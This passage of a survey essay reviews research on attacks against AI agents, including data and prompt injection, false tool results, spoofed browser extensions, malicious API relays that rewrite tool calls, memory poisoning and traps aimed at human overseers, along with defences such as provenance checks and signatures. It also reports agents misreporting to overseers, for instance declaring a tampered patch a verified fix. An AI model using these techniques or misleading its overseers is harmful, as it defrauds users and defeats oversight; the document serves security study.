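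| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field's name | 28.7% |
| Two models (CaMeL, no policy) | One model reads outside text and another chooses the tool calls | 25.0% |
| Data tracking (CaMeL, normal) | Labels data by origin and limits their use | 23.1% |
| Action rules (Progent) | Restricts which calls and values are allowed | 22.2% |
| Strict data tracking (CaMeL, strict) | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

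The input filter caught 326 of the 935 instructions but none of the 108 data injections, because these contained nothing that resembled an order. The output filter failed because it checked whether the agent was still doing what the user wanted, and the agent was. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human, but only one of its explanations identified the planted data as the cause, and the other 13 would have misdirected a reviewer.

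Dividing the work between two models didn't solve the problem either. The model that chose the tool calls never saw the attacker's email, but the model that read the email extracted a false sender and passed it on. Normal data tracking should have caught such cases, but it failed partly because a programming error dropped the labels. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but agents completed 36.5 percent of their ordinary tasks, down from 86.5 percent with no added defence. They completed 81.4 percent with action rules and 83.3 percent with random tags.

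Random identifiers are also why the button attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas gives each element a random identifier when it loads the page, so an attacker who posted a review last week cannot know today's identifier for "Buy Now". In the researchers' tests, the identifiers had six characters. If each character is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible identifiers. On web pages, fake entries with a wrong identifier or none never succeeded, but those with the correct one succeeded 60 to 100 percent of the time, so the protection there depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the identifier.

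The tags helped less in complete agents because some attacks did not have to imitate a particular field. For example, if the manager asks for the total of last month's payments and an attacker has planted a fake payment in the list, the agent may add up every entry, including the one without the right tag. Choi and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded followed this pattern.

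Another option is to delete anything that resembles a delimiter from text that outsiders can write. This cut the success rate of attacks on the models to at most 3 percent for JSON and 27 percent for web pages. But so many characters can serve as fake delimiters that the filter also damaged ordinary links and file paths. Accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent.

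The gap between 0.2 and 49.1 percent probably overstates how inherently different the two attacks are. The instruction injections were already public, so developers could train against them, while the data injections were new and targeted a known weakness. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises familiar attacks from one that can identify where a text came from, and only the second ability would protect it from new attacks. The Gray Swan competition showed that skilled people can still hijack well-trained models with instructions. The comparison shows that current defences mostly do not address data injection. A fairer test of which attack is harder to stop would let the same attackers adapt both.

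### False claims in a genuine format

An attacker doesn't need to forge a boundary if they can put false data where real data belongs. Choi and colleagues contrast their own attack with one in which job applicants hide invented experience in a CV. The screening model correctly reads the invented experience as part of the CV but wrongly treats it as true.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied this kind of deception in more than 11,000 runs with five agents. They used a program placed between each agent and its tools to alter the results while keeping their usual format. They tested false claims, meant to change what the agent believes, and navigational traps, meant to waste its effort.

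For the false claims, the agents used a search tool to judge whether statements were true. Each search returned ten passages, and in the attacks the researchers made some of them false. Excluding cases in which the agent declined to decide, the agents were wrong 7.9 percent of the time without an attack, 40.2 percent with one false passage, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. An attacker who can place a single page among the search results therefore achieves most of the effect of placing five.

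Tone also mattered. Models reached wrong verdicts 54.8 percent of the time when passages used the neutral style of a news agency, 42.4 percent when they were formal and full of citations, and 36.9 percent when they were informal rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to distrust text written to persuade them, but not text that merely sounds factual. Invoices are usually written in a similarly neutral style.

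They also report that the agents wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of cautiously worded true claims, compared with 6.8 percent of confidently worded ones. If so, an attacker could get agents to reject a true claim by adding qualifications to it. The evidence is thin, because only two of the five agents showed the effect and the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 15 true claims per agent.

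### Papers that cite each other

For the navigational traps, the agents had to review the research on a subject using at most ten tool calls. They could search a collection of 9,878 real papers, open one and follow its references. The researchers added fake papers whose references led to other fakes and eventually back to the start. A run counted as trapped if the agent opened any fake paper.

The table gives the results for the five original agents and for five newer ones, which Zhan and colleagues tested on 100 cases per attack.

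| Agent's model | Wrong verdicts when half the passages were false | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

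Llama's entry rate is low because it hardly used its tools, which also makes it of little use as an agent. It opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended in a trap, so the low rate does not show that it can resist false data.

Once trapped, the four other original agents spent between 44 and 73 percent of their look-ups on fake papers. The quality of the fakes mattered more than the length of the loop, which made little difference. Fake papers attributed to prestigious journals trapped 55.4 percent of runs, while those with obvious oddities trapped 26.4 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often detected that well-known papers were missing and fell back on its training. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes mentioned the same gap but kept following the fake references.

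The newer models resisted false claims better, with 42.5 percent wrong verdicts on average compared with 58.4 percent for the original five. They entered traps in 72.7 percent of runs, the same as the average for the original agents excluding Llama, but they got out sooner and wasted an average of 35.9 percent of their look-ups.

### How separate the two weaknesses are

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and resisting traps are independent abilities. Their main evidence is that a statistical model trained to predict the success of one kind of attack did little better than guessing on the other. The model used features of the text and the agent's behaviour. They measured its performance by AUC, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.5 for guesses. The AUC was 0.55 when the model was trained on false claims and tested on traps (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.67),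 and 0.58 in the other direction (0.53 to 0.62).

These scores are close to chance, so the features that make a false claim convincing are poor predictors of whether a trap will work. This finding is about individual attacks, and an agent's resistance to one kind may still be related to its resistance to the other. The table gives some evidence that it is. The agents' ranks are fairly similar across the two attacks, although Zhan and colleagues write that they invert. Qwen2.5-72B was the most vulnerable of the original agents to both, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both among the newer models. Five agents in each group are too few to establish whether the two kinds of resistance are related.

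The results support the weaker conclusion that a good score on false claims does not guarantee a good score on traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts of the ten agents but still entered a trap in more than half of its runs.

The two attacks also overlap. Original agents went round a loop repeatedly in only 0.9 percent of runs. In nearly half of the runs that entered a trap, the agent accepted a fake paper as a source without ever looping. GPT-4o, for example, presented an invented survey article as a key work in its field. That agent held a false belief, so the trap worked in the same way as a false claim.

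The attacks differ more clearly in how easy they are to detect. Zhan and colleagues tried a filter for statistically unusual text and, separately, a prompt that told agents to scrutinise their tools' results. Each cut the success rate of traps from 48.5 percent to zero, because a trap leaves a pattern over several steps. False claims still succeeded 22 percent of the time with the filter and 14 percent with the prompt, down from 41 percent. Both defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, from 83 percent to 48 percent with the filter and 54 percent with the prompt.

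### Who is entitled to say what

Neither study covers a case that falls between the forged source and the false fact. Suppose a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant in a delivery app. One restaurant has a rating of 4.5 and another 3.9. The owner of the second can edit only the descriptive tags on its listing, and writes in them that the platform has raised its rating to 4.9. The agent orders from the second restaurant. The tag does not imitate another field, and the model may correctly identify it as a tag, but a tag is not a valid source for a rating.

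In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) describe this example and call the fault provenance overreach, because the text goes beyond what its source has the authority to establish. By their definition, it would be overreach even if the claim were true. Their defence, also called PIPES, uses a second model to check each part of a tool's result before the agent reads it. A part fails if it conveys something that does not belong there or contradicts a more trusted source.

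For a tool with fixed fields, the developer can write down in advance what each field is for and who controls it. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES bases its expectations for them on what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the mailbox to find a login code from GitHub, a stranger's email offering one would fail the check. In the experiments, PIPES deleted whatever failed, but a company could instead show a warning or ask a human.

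Kariyappa and colleagues tested it on 195 attacks in simulated shopping, travel, programming and everyday tasks. In each, an attacking model could rewrite one part of one tool's result. The model had ten attempts, and after each failure it could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, which is far more than a real attacker would normally see.

| Agent's model and measure | No defence | PIPES |
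|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, attacks that succeeded | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ordinary work completed | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, attacks that succeeded | 21.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ordinary work completed | 84.0% | 86.5% |

On Gemma, the best of the other defences they tested let through about 11 percent of attacks on average, and the agent completed 83 percent of its ordinary work. Gemma was the attacker against both agents, and a stronger model might have succeeded more often. The test fixed where the attacker could write but not what it wrote, so some successful attacks may have used planted instructions. The comparison also left out strict data tracking, the only method that stopped every attack in Choi and colleagues' test.

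*SPILLWAY* (2026) applies a related idea when the agent acts. If the user did not name an address, the agent can send something to it only if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for identities, or if a rule permits it. An ordinary program extracts these fields, so a fake record in an email's body is still treated as body text, however convincing it looks to the model. Under a check like this, the publisher's agent could pay an account number from the company's supplier records but not one from an email.

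Both defences depend on the honesty of whoever fills in the trusted field. PIPES checks the authority of a value's source, not whether the value is true, so a false value passes if it comes from the expected source and nothing more trusted contradicts it. *SPILLWAY* leaves tool providers who write false identities out of scope. If a thief has changed Norland Paper's account number in the supplier records, both defences will let the payment through.

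### One class or several

The AgentDojo comparison is good evidence for separating perception attacks from intention attacks. A company that tested its agent only with planted instructions could find that 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded and conclude that the agent was safe, even though nearly half of the data injections would work. Some builders of training data have adopted this distinction. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), for example, lists misinformation (false or outdated claims without instructions) separately from indirect prompt injection.

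The division sorts attacks by their effect on the agent, which need not match their cause. If Ye and colleagues are right, a model obeys a fake order and believes a fake sender for the same reason. Some defences do not need the division either. A command hidden in a restaurant's tags would fail the same PIPES check as a false rating, because neither belongs there. People who train models or screen tool outputs may therefore do better to group attacks by the source they imitate.

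Perception attacks also need subcategories, because the same false account number could reach the publisher's agent in three ways, and a different check would expose each.

| How the false number arrives | What the model gets wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in a stranger's email imitate a second email from Norland Paper | Who wrote the text | The sender's address in the mail service's own record |
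| A stranger's email states that the publisher has approved a new account for Norland Paper | What the sender has the authority to establish | A rule that account numbers must come from the supplier records |
| A thief has changed the number in the supplier records | Only the number, since the source is the right one | A telephone call to Norland Paper |

Random tags would help against the imitation but not the other two attacks. The rule about supplier records would stop both emails but leave the agent exposed to the altered record. A single success rate for "perception attacks" would depend mostly on which of the three the testers included.

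Navigational traps fit the class less well. An agent that cites a fake paper has a false belief about the research, but one that only runs out of tool calls may believe nothing false about its subject. The harm is then wasted work, which security engineers would usually call a loss of availability. A test should count the two outcomes separately, even if the same fake papers cause both.

An agent can also be misled over several steps. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that answers plausibly while the agent tries it out, and does harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition, such as an export with cross-checking turned off. The agent is wrong about whether the tool is trustworthy rather than about any fact it returned, and no single answer need look suspicious. Yan and colleagues had models judge the final call together with a summary of the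 tool's earlier behaviour. The best model accepted 4.2 percent of the harmful calls and rejected 5.0 percent of the harmless ones.

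## Someone between the agent and its tools

Anyone who emails the publisher can add false text to what its agent reads, but the rest of the mailbox stays genuine. An intermediary can replace everything the agent reads, and may also change what the agent sends. The computer between the surgeon's console and the Raven II could do both. In spring 2026, one researcher replaced everything an agent saw of its user's browser, and a separate team found services already in use that rewrote agents' tool calls.

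### A browser that only the agent saw

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, can read and operate a user's Chrome browser through an extension. The application and the extension exchange messages through an Anthropic server called the bridge. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes how a researcher at that security vendor took the extension's place:

1. A program running under the victim's user account copied the token that kept the victim logged in to Claude.
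2. The researcher exchanged this token for one that the bridge accepts.
3. The bridge used signs of activity, without cryptographic proof of identity, to choose which device should answer the agent. The researcher's program displaced the real extension.
4. When the agent asked for the open tabs or the text of a page, the program sent an invented answer.

The victim had four tabs open, but the agent reported two fake ones. It then summarised pages that did not exist and attributed them to trusted sites. The bridge did not require signatures on tool results, so the false results arrived in the same format and through the same channel as real ones. The victim could have exposed the attack by comparing the summary with the real tabs still on screen, but people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the pages.

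The researcher also tried to turn this perception attack into an intention attack by planting commands in the invented pages. Early versions addressed AI assistants openly, later ones hid the text from human readers, and others disguised the commands as routine website administration. None of the 14 versions made the agent run code. The agent sometimes noticed that the text did not match the style of the supposed site, or checked a claim with a web search.

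The agent thus refused planted commands but repeated planted facts, the same pattern that Choi and colleagues found when they compared instruction injection with data injection. False facts can also achieve the attacker's goal through the user. In Preamble's demonstration, the invented content offered fake software to install. A user who trusts the agent's summary might install it herself, even if the agent refuses to run code.

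The evidence is limited because one researcher tested one product on three of their own devices, and the vendor sells protection against such attacks. Even if the 14 variants were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 19 percent. Preamble itself warns that the result does not prove that every planted command would fail.

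### What the attacker already had

According to Preamble, Anthropic classified the findings as "Informative" because the attack starts outside its threat model, the set of attackers that a product is meant to withstand. A program that runs as the user can already read her files, record her keystrokes and capture her screen, and Anthropic does not try to protect Claude Desktop from such a program. Preamble calls this position reasonable and consistent with industry practice.

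The argument is strong for the computer the attacker has broken into, but weaker for the user's other devices. The bridge checked which user a token belonged to, not which device, so a token copied from one computer also worked for Chrome on any other device signed in to the same account. Someone who had broken into the manager's laptop could falsify what an agent read on her office computer. Tying each token to one device, as Preamble recommends, would prevent this.

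A thief with access to the manager's computer might still prefer to deceive the agent, because the bank may notice if the thief steals her password and logs in from elsewhere. When the agent reads a false account number, the publisher's own software makes the payment in the usual way.

### Relays that rewrote tool calls

Many developers connect their agents to models through a relay, also called a router, which forwards requests to several companies' models through one account. Relays often offer lower prices or access from countries where a company does not sell it. Encryption protects the connection on either side of the relay, but the relay decrypts each message before sending it on, so its operator can read and change every message. One relay may buy its access from another. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, notes that the user chooses only the first relay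 in such a chain and cannot see the others.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays from online shops and marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. They planted login details for Amazon's cloud service and a cryptocurrency key in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them. They divide the attacks into two main classes, the first of which has two variants.

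| Class | What the relay does | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Payload injection (AC-1) | Rewrites a tool call on its way from the model to the agent's software | 9 relays: 1 paid and 8 free |
| Dependency-targeted injection (AC-1.a) | Replaces a software package in an install command with a malicious one | Counted among the 9 |
| Conditional delivery (AC-1.b) | Rewrites calls only when a trigger occurs | 2 of the 9 |
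| Secret exfiltration (AC-2) | Copies passwords and keys without changing the traffic | 17 relays used the planted cloud credentials and 1 emptied the cryptocurrency wallet |

The triggers make such relays hard to find. Crosley, who worked from the full paper, reports that one relay began tampering only after 50 requests. The other rewrote calls only in projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent appeared to be running tool calls without asking for approval. A short test would have found nothing wrong with either, so the researchers may have missed others.

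About 2 percent of the relays rewrote calls. Most of the sampled relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the sample left out relays that companies run under contract, so the figure does not describe relays in general. One of the 28 paid relays was malicious, which is too few to show whether paying makes a difference.

An honest operator can also expose its customers if its relay is poorly secured. Liu and colleagues set up such relays as decoys, and other people sent traffic through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without approval, so a rewritten command would probably have run immediately.

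A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses from relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but it tested different relays in a different way. The researchers did not run any tools or plant secrets, and their separate test requests would not have triggered a relay that tampers only during unsupervised programming sessions. They chose their 20 relays partly because these had English interfaces and took ordinary card or PayPal payments. Even if 2 percent of all relays rewrote calls, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65 percent of the time.

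Four of these relays returned tool calls even though Wu and colleagues had switched tools off in the request. Nobody can tell from outside whether a relay added those calls, the model ignored the setting, or an error occurred in converting formats. None of the relays repeated this in a second round.

### From an altered call to an executed one

A rewritten tool call does harm only if the agent's software carries it out. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded ordinary runs of three real programming tasks and replayed them through their own relay, which inserted one malicious tool call per run. The 400 malicious calls they wrote included commands that stole passwords and edits that introduced bugs.

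The relay inserted the calls in four ways. It replaced the model's response, added a call to the response, added a call and rewrote the accompanying explanation to fit, or generated a new response that blended the real answer with the malicious one. With approvals switched off, none of the four agents blocked any of the calls, whichever method the relay used.

More cautious settings did not help either. Claude Code has a planning mode that should only read files, but the software enforced this limit by instructing the model, which had no effect on calls the model had not written. Some agents ask a second model to review risky calls, but those review requests went through the same relay. The study left out settings in which a person approves each step, so it does not show how many calls an attentive developer would have stopped.

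The share of the tasks that Claude Code completed fell by less than 1 percentage point with two of the models behind it and by about 7 points with the other two. A developer who judged the agent by whether it had fixed the bug might well have noticed nothing. The study used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so these small differences are less certain than the complete failure to block calls.

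Fu and colleagues then tried two extra defences on Claude Code. The first, a list of permitted websites and software packages, stopped 30.8 to 44.1 percent of the malicious calls, depending on how the relay had inserted them. The second used models that reviewed the calls, which the software contacted directly rather than through the relay. These models stopped 39.1 to 64.4 percent of the malicious calls, but between 9 and 53 percent of the calls they blocked were harmless.

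Liu and colleagues had reported much better results for a similar list. By Crosley's account, it blocked every attack in an artificial test and wrongly blocked 1.0 percent of harmless commands. But it only had to handle commands that downloaded or installed something. Nearly a third of Fu and colleagues' malicious calls created or edited files, and a bad line of code may not mention any website or package. Liu and colleagues' list also failed every time against an attacker who hosted the malicious program on a permitted site or had already put it on the computer.

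Altered code can pass a developer's usual checks. In *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a relay changed one line of a bug fix for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The original line neutralised any code that visitors typed into a page, and the new line let it through. Claude Code applied the change, all the tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models the researchers tried.

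Across 60 Django cases, patches failed a hidden security check 69.0 percent of the time under attack and 10.5 percent of the time without an attack. The attacked patches passed the public tests in 51.7 percent of cases. These rates do not show how many patches were insecure and also passed, but for a set of shorter programming problems, Luo and colleagues report that 99.7 percent of the attacked solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

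### Which link the attacker holds

An intermediary could interfere at any of four points in the agent's loop.

| Link | What the attacker changes | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool to software | The tool's result | Perception attack | The invented tabs in ToolJack |
| Software to model | The context, including earlier results | Perception attack, or intention attack if the attacker adds an instruction | A relay replaces the account number in a supplier record |
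| Model to software | The tool call | Action attack | The nine relays that rewrote calls |
| Software to tool | The tool call, after any checks by the software | Action attack | Someone alters a transfer request on its way to the bank |

ToolJack's attacker could invent the browser's results but could not change what the model wrote. A relay carries traffic to and from the model, so it can alter both tool results and tool calls. Nobody has confirmed that a relay on the market changes contexts, but five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The operators may have added hidden text to the requests or altered the counts.

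An attacker who controls both links can hide a theft from the model. Suppose the publisher's agent reaches its model through a malicious relay. The model requests a transfer of 4,200 euros to Norland Paper, and the relay replaces the account number with a thief's. The software makes the transfer, and the bank's confirmation shows the thief's number. The relay puts Norland Paper's number back before passing the confirmation to the model. The model then reports that the supplier has received the money, which is consistent with everything it has read.

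This is what Teixeira and colleagues call a covert attack, but it needs far less knowledge than one on an industrial plant because the relay only has to swap two account numbers.

If the relay does not restore the original number, the software's history contains the altered call as though the model had written it. The model reads that history at the next step, so an action attack can give it a false record of what it decided.

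The case counts as an action attack only if we treat the model's output as the agent's decision. The software executed exactly the call it received, so a monitor that compares calls received with calls executed would find no difference. The manager does have independent evidence, because the software's log and the bank statement both show the thief's number and neither reaches her through the relay.

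### Signing, encryption and attested hardware

Encrypting each connection does not protect an agent from its relay, because the relay is the intended endpoint of both connections. Encrypting whole messages between the agent and the model's provider would protect them from the relay, but it would also hide the name of the requested model, which the relay needs to route the request.

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of a response that determine what the agent does. For each response, their system, called sign-c, signs

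b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s identifies the session, t identifies the step within it, q is the request, and c stands for the tool calls in the response. The function κ puts them into a standard form, and H computes a short fingerprint of the result. A small program beside the agent repeats the calculation and passes on the tool call only if the values match and the signature is valid. If a relay changes an account number, the last fingerprint no longer matches. If it resends an old call, the session or step is wrong.

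The standard form matters because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the exact text. The checking program must also be set in advance to require the provider's signature, or a relay could remove it and the program would still accept the response.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 genuine responses in one set. It added about 3 milliseconds to a typical wait of nearly 18 seconds. The tests of harmless reformatting changed only field order and spacing, and the researchers ran the signing program themselves. According to Crosley, the April study of relays found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

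The signature also does not protect the model's prose, so a relay could let the correct transfer through and alter the final report to the manager. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that should prevent this too. It encrypts the message body but leaves the model's name readable.

ToolJack calls for signatures on the results that tools return to the agent. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an extension to the Model Context Protocol in which each message carries the time, a random number, and a code that only someone with the right key can compute. The receiving software rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or that reuse a random number. This would prevent an intermediary without the key from forging or replaying results.

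Such a key would have to be out of the attacker's reach. ToolJack's researcher copied a login token from the victim's computer, and might have been able to copy a signing key stored the same way. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it would prevent copying, but a malicious program on that computer might still change a page before the extension reads and signs it.

What a signature protects against also depends on who signs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's software signs a record of each tool call and its result with a key the model cannot access. This prevents a model from claiming to have run a search that never took place. It would not have exposed ToolJack, because the software would have signed the invented tabs as the result it received.

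Attested hardware runs the relay's work inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system in which the user's software checks this statement before sending anything. The program in the enclave passes messages on unchanged, while account management and billing stay outside.

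All four classes of relay attack worked on an ordinary relay in the researchers' tests, and none worked on AEGIS, which added about 6 milliseconds to a small request. The relay operator could still see the size and timing of messages, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. AEGIS also assumes an honest provider and hardware that does not leak.

| Measure | False results from a tool connection | Calls rewritten by a relay | Secrets copied by a relay |
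|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting each connection separately | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Signatures by the tool | Stopped if the attacker cannot use the key | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Signatures by the model's provider | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Encrypting message bodies past the relay | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped, except for size and timing |
| Attested relay | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped, except for size and timing |

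### Genuine messages with false content

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have been wrong or dishonest. If a thief has altered Norland Paper's account number in the publisher's records, the database will still sign the false number. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that a signed token count on a bill does not prove that the count is correct.

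Signatures on the tools themselves have a similar limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that reads text from scanned documents. It did its job, but it also kept confidential data from earlier calls and added them to its next request to a permitted outside service. A security program from Meta blocked the tool's direct transfers to a forbidden address, but missed the hidden data in every trial. Aun and colleagues prevented the leak by running each call in fresh copies of the tool, each given only the data its destination was allowed to see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs.

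Attestation has the same gap, because it identifies the program in the enclave but someone still has to read that program to learn whether it is harmless. For this reason, Xie and colleagues kept the part that needs checking to 851 lines. They also planted ten faults in the code to test whether programming agents could review it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

Signatures can still help trace the source of an attack afterward. If the publisher pays a thief and the false account number appears in a result with a valid signature from the supplier database, the manager can start by investigating the people and programs that can edit or sign those records. Without signatures, she would also have to suspect every connection between the database and the agent.

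## Two research taxonomies: AI Agent Traps and the belief, intention and permission model

Several taxonomies classify attacks by the part of the agent they affect. An early one, *A Trembling House of Cards?* (2024), divides an agent into perception, brain and action. The brain covers planning and memory, and action covers tools and a robot's body. The paper describes 12 hypothetical attacks on an imaginary agent and cites earlier attacks on language models to support them.

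In its perception examples, a dishonest seller fills product descriptions with false claims, posts fake reviews and retouches photographs, none of which has to contain an instruction. The seller may also hide an instruction in a photograph, and planted instructions appear under the other two headings too. They count as attacks on the brain when a website returns them in response to the agent's action, and as attacks on action when they are in a tool's documentation. In all three cases the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, so the class mostly records where the text was.

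The classification of one robot example is odd for a similar reason. A malicious user asks a household robot to rinse a mug at a sink that does not exist, and the robot knocks over a decorative fountain that it mistook for the sink. The paper lists the attack under action because the robot has a body, even though the robot misidentified what it saw.

### Six kinds of trap

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI Agent Traps*, a broader scheme that also covers groups of agents and the people who oversee them. They define a trap as content placed in a web page or other digital resource specifically to misdirect or exploit an agent, and they sort traps by target.

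| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A web page contains an instruction in invisible text |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | A page keeps describing a product as the industry standard |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Someone uploads false documents to a company wiki that the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email makes the agent send private data to an outsider |
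| Systemic | Groups of agents | A fake financial report makes many trading agents sell at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The overseer | The agent presents a harmful step in a reassuring technical summary |

The evidence varies a good deal between classes. For content injection, Franklin and colleagues cite Verma and Yadav, who hid instructions in 280 web pages and changed 15 to 29 percent of the resulting summaries, depending on the model. They also cite the WASP benchmark, in which planted instructions at least partly diverted agents in up to 86 percent of scenarios, though the attacker fully succeeded much less often. Some traps are invisible even to a careful person, because a server can recognise a visiting agent and send it a different version of a page that looks the same. The publisher's manager could open the page herself and find nothing wrong.

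The evidence for semantic manipulation is less direct. Shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories, and models judged the same text differently when researchers changed the author's name. These experiments show that context can sway a model, but an attacker also needs to control the direction. Experiments with maths problems provide better evidence, because including "more" or "less" in the wording shifted models' answers in the direction the word suggested.

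Memory has its own class because a false entry can persist across sessions and users. Truong-Le and colleagues also treat it separately, and note that poisoned content can have no effect until the agent retrieves it for a later task. Chen and colleagues planted memory entries that agents retrieved when a later request contained a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and left the agents' ordinary behaviour largely unaffected.

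Reported success rates for behavioural control range from about 20 percent, for simple messages that asked a banking agent for personal data, to up to 93 percent, for fake notifications on Android phones. The tests used different agents and tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 resist planted instructions much better.

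The evidence for systemic traps comes mostly from analogies and simulations. In the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash", one large automated sell order led trading programs to sell in response to each other. Researchers have also fed navigation apps false traffic data from invented drivers, which can steer real drivers into a jam. Neither case involved language models, but Franklin and colleagues expect agents built on similar models to react to the same signal in similar ways.

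According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. His paper, however, calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps a "more theoretical attack surface" and describes one systemic trap as still rather hypothetical. In that trap, several agents unknowingly assemble a malicious instruction from harmless fragments.

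### Why the overseer is on the list

Franklin and colleagues include the overseer because human approval may be the last defence in a critical system. In a human-in-the-loop trap, the attacker uses the agent to target the overseer. The agent might ask for approval so often that the overseer stops reading the requests, or describe its work in technical terms that a non-expert would probably accept. Such traps could exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. This bias can make people follow bad advice or miss a problem because no warning appeared.

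A taxonomy that ends with the agent's actions would include the publisher's manager only as a safeguard. Treating her as a target raises the question of what she would see if the attacker had written the approval request.

Franklin and colleagues call attacks that deceive an agent's overseer largely unexplored, and they cite no experiment in which an attacker did this. Their main evidence is an incident report about invisible text that can make AI summarisers repeat commands for installing ransomware as if they were steps to fix a problem.

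The ransomware case is also an example of content injection. This overlap is probably unavoidable, because an attacker who wants to reach the overseer through the agent must first influence the agent. The "human-in-the-loop" class covers only the final stage of the attack, so a second class is needed to describe how the attacker influenced the agent.

### Hidden commands and explicit commands

The main strength of *AI Agent Traps* is its breadth. It covers attacks that a list of prompt injections would leave out, such as a slanted product page, a false document that sits in a wiki for months, and a rumour that leads thousands of trading agents to trade in the same direction. Franklin and colleagues point out that many of the classes have no standard test, so the scheme is a good guide to what to test next.

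AI Agent Traps is less useful for deciding which category a particular attack belongs to. Its content injection category covers hidden commands and its behavioural control category covers explicit ones, but a hidden sentence in the invoice email that makes the publisher's agent send out its customer list fits both. Franklin and colleagues separate one kind of behavioural trap, embedded text that overrides a model's safety training, from commands buried in a page's code because the embedded text is visible on the page. That distinction concerns concealment and has little to do with whether the attack targets perception or action.

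Semantic manipulation has a similar problem. Its definition excludes overt commands, yet the class includes malicious instructions that pose as a security exercise to get past a safety check. Franklin and colleagues accept that some traps overlap, so this does not invalidate the taxonomy, but it makes counts by class hard to interpret.

"Perception" also has an unusual meaning here, because an agent that reads invisible text has read the page correctly, and more completely than a person would. The harm comes when the agent obeys the text, so most content injection is an intention attack when classified by its effect.

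The definition also depends on the content creator's intent. Franklin and colleagues want regulation to distinguish deliberate traps from content that an agent misunderstands, which makes sense for deciding who is liable. The distinction is less useful for the website owners in Google's survey who asked for fuller summaries, since they may not have meant to misdirect anyone.

### From a belief to a permitted act

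The belief, intention and permission (B-I-P) model, introduced in December 2025, follows an attack through the agent instead of assigning it to one part. Its developers surveyed more than 200 papers and concluded that threats as different as prompt injection and malicious tools all arise because companies fix an agent's permissions in advance, while the reliability of what the agent has read keeps changing.

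In this model, a belief is what the agent infers about the current state of the world from its instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool outputs. An intention is a provisional plan that nobody has yet authorised. Permission is a decision about that particular plan, and depends on how risky the action is and how far the system can trust what led to it. The model writes the first two stages as

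B′ = Update(B, O) and I′ = f(B′, G)

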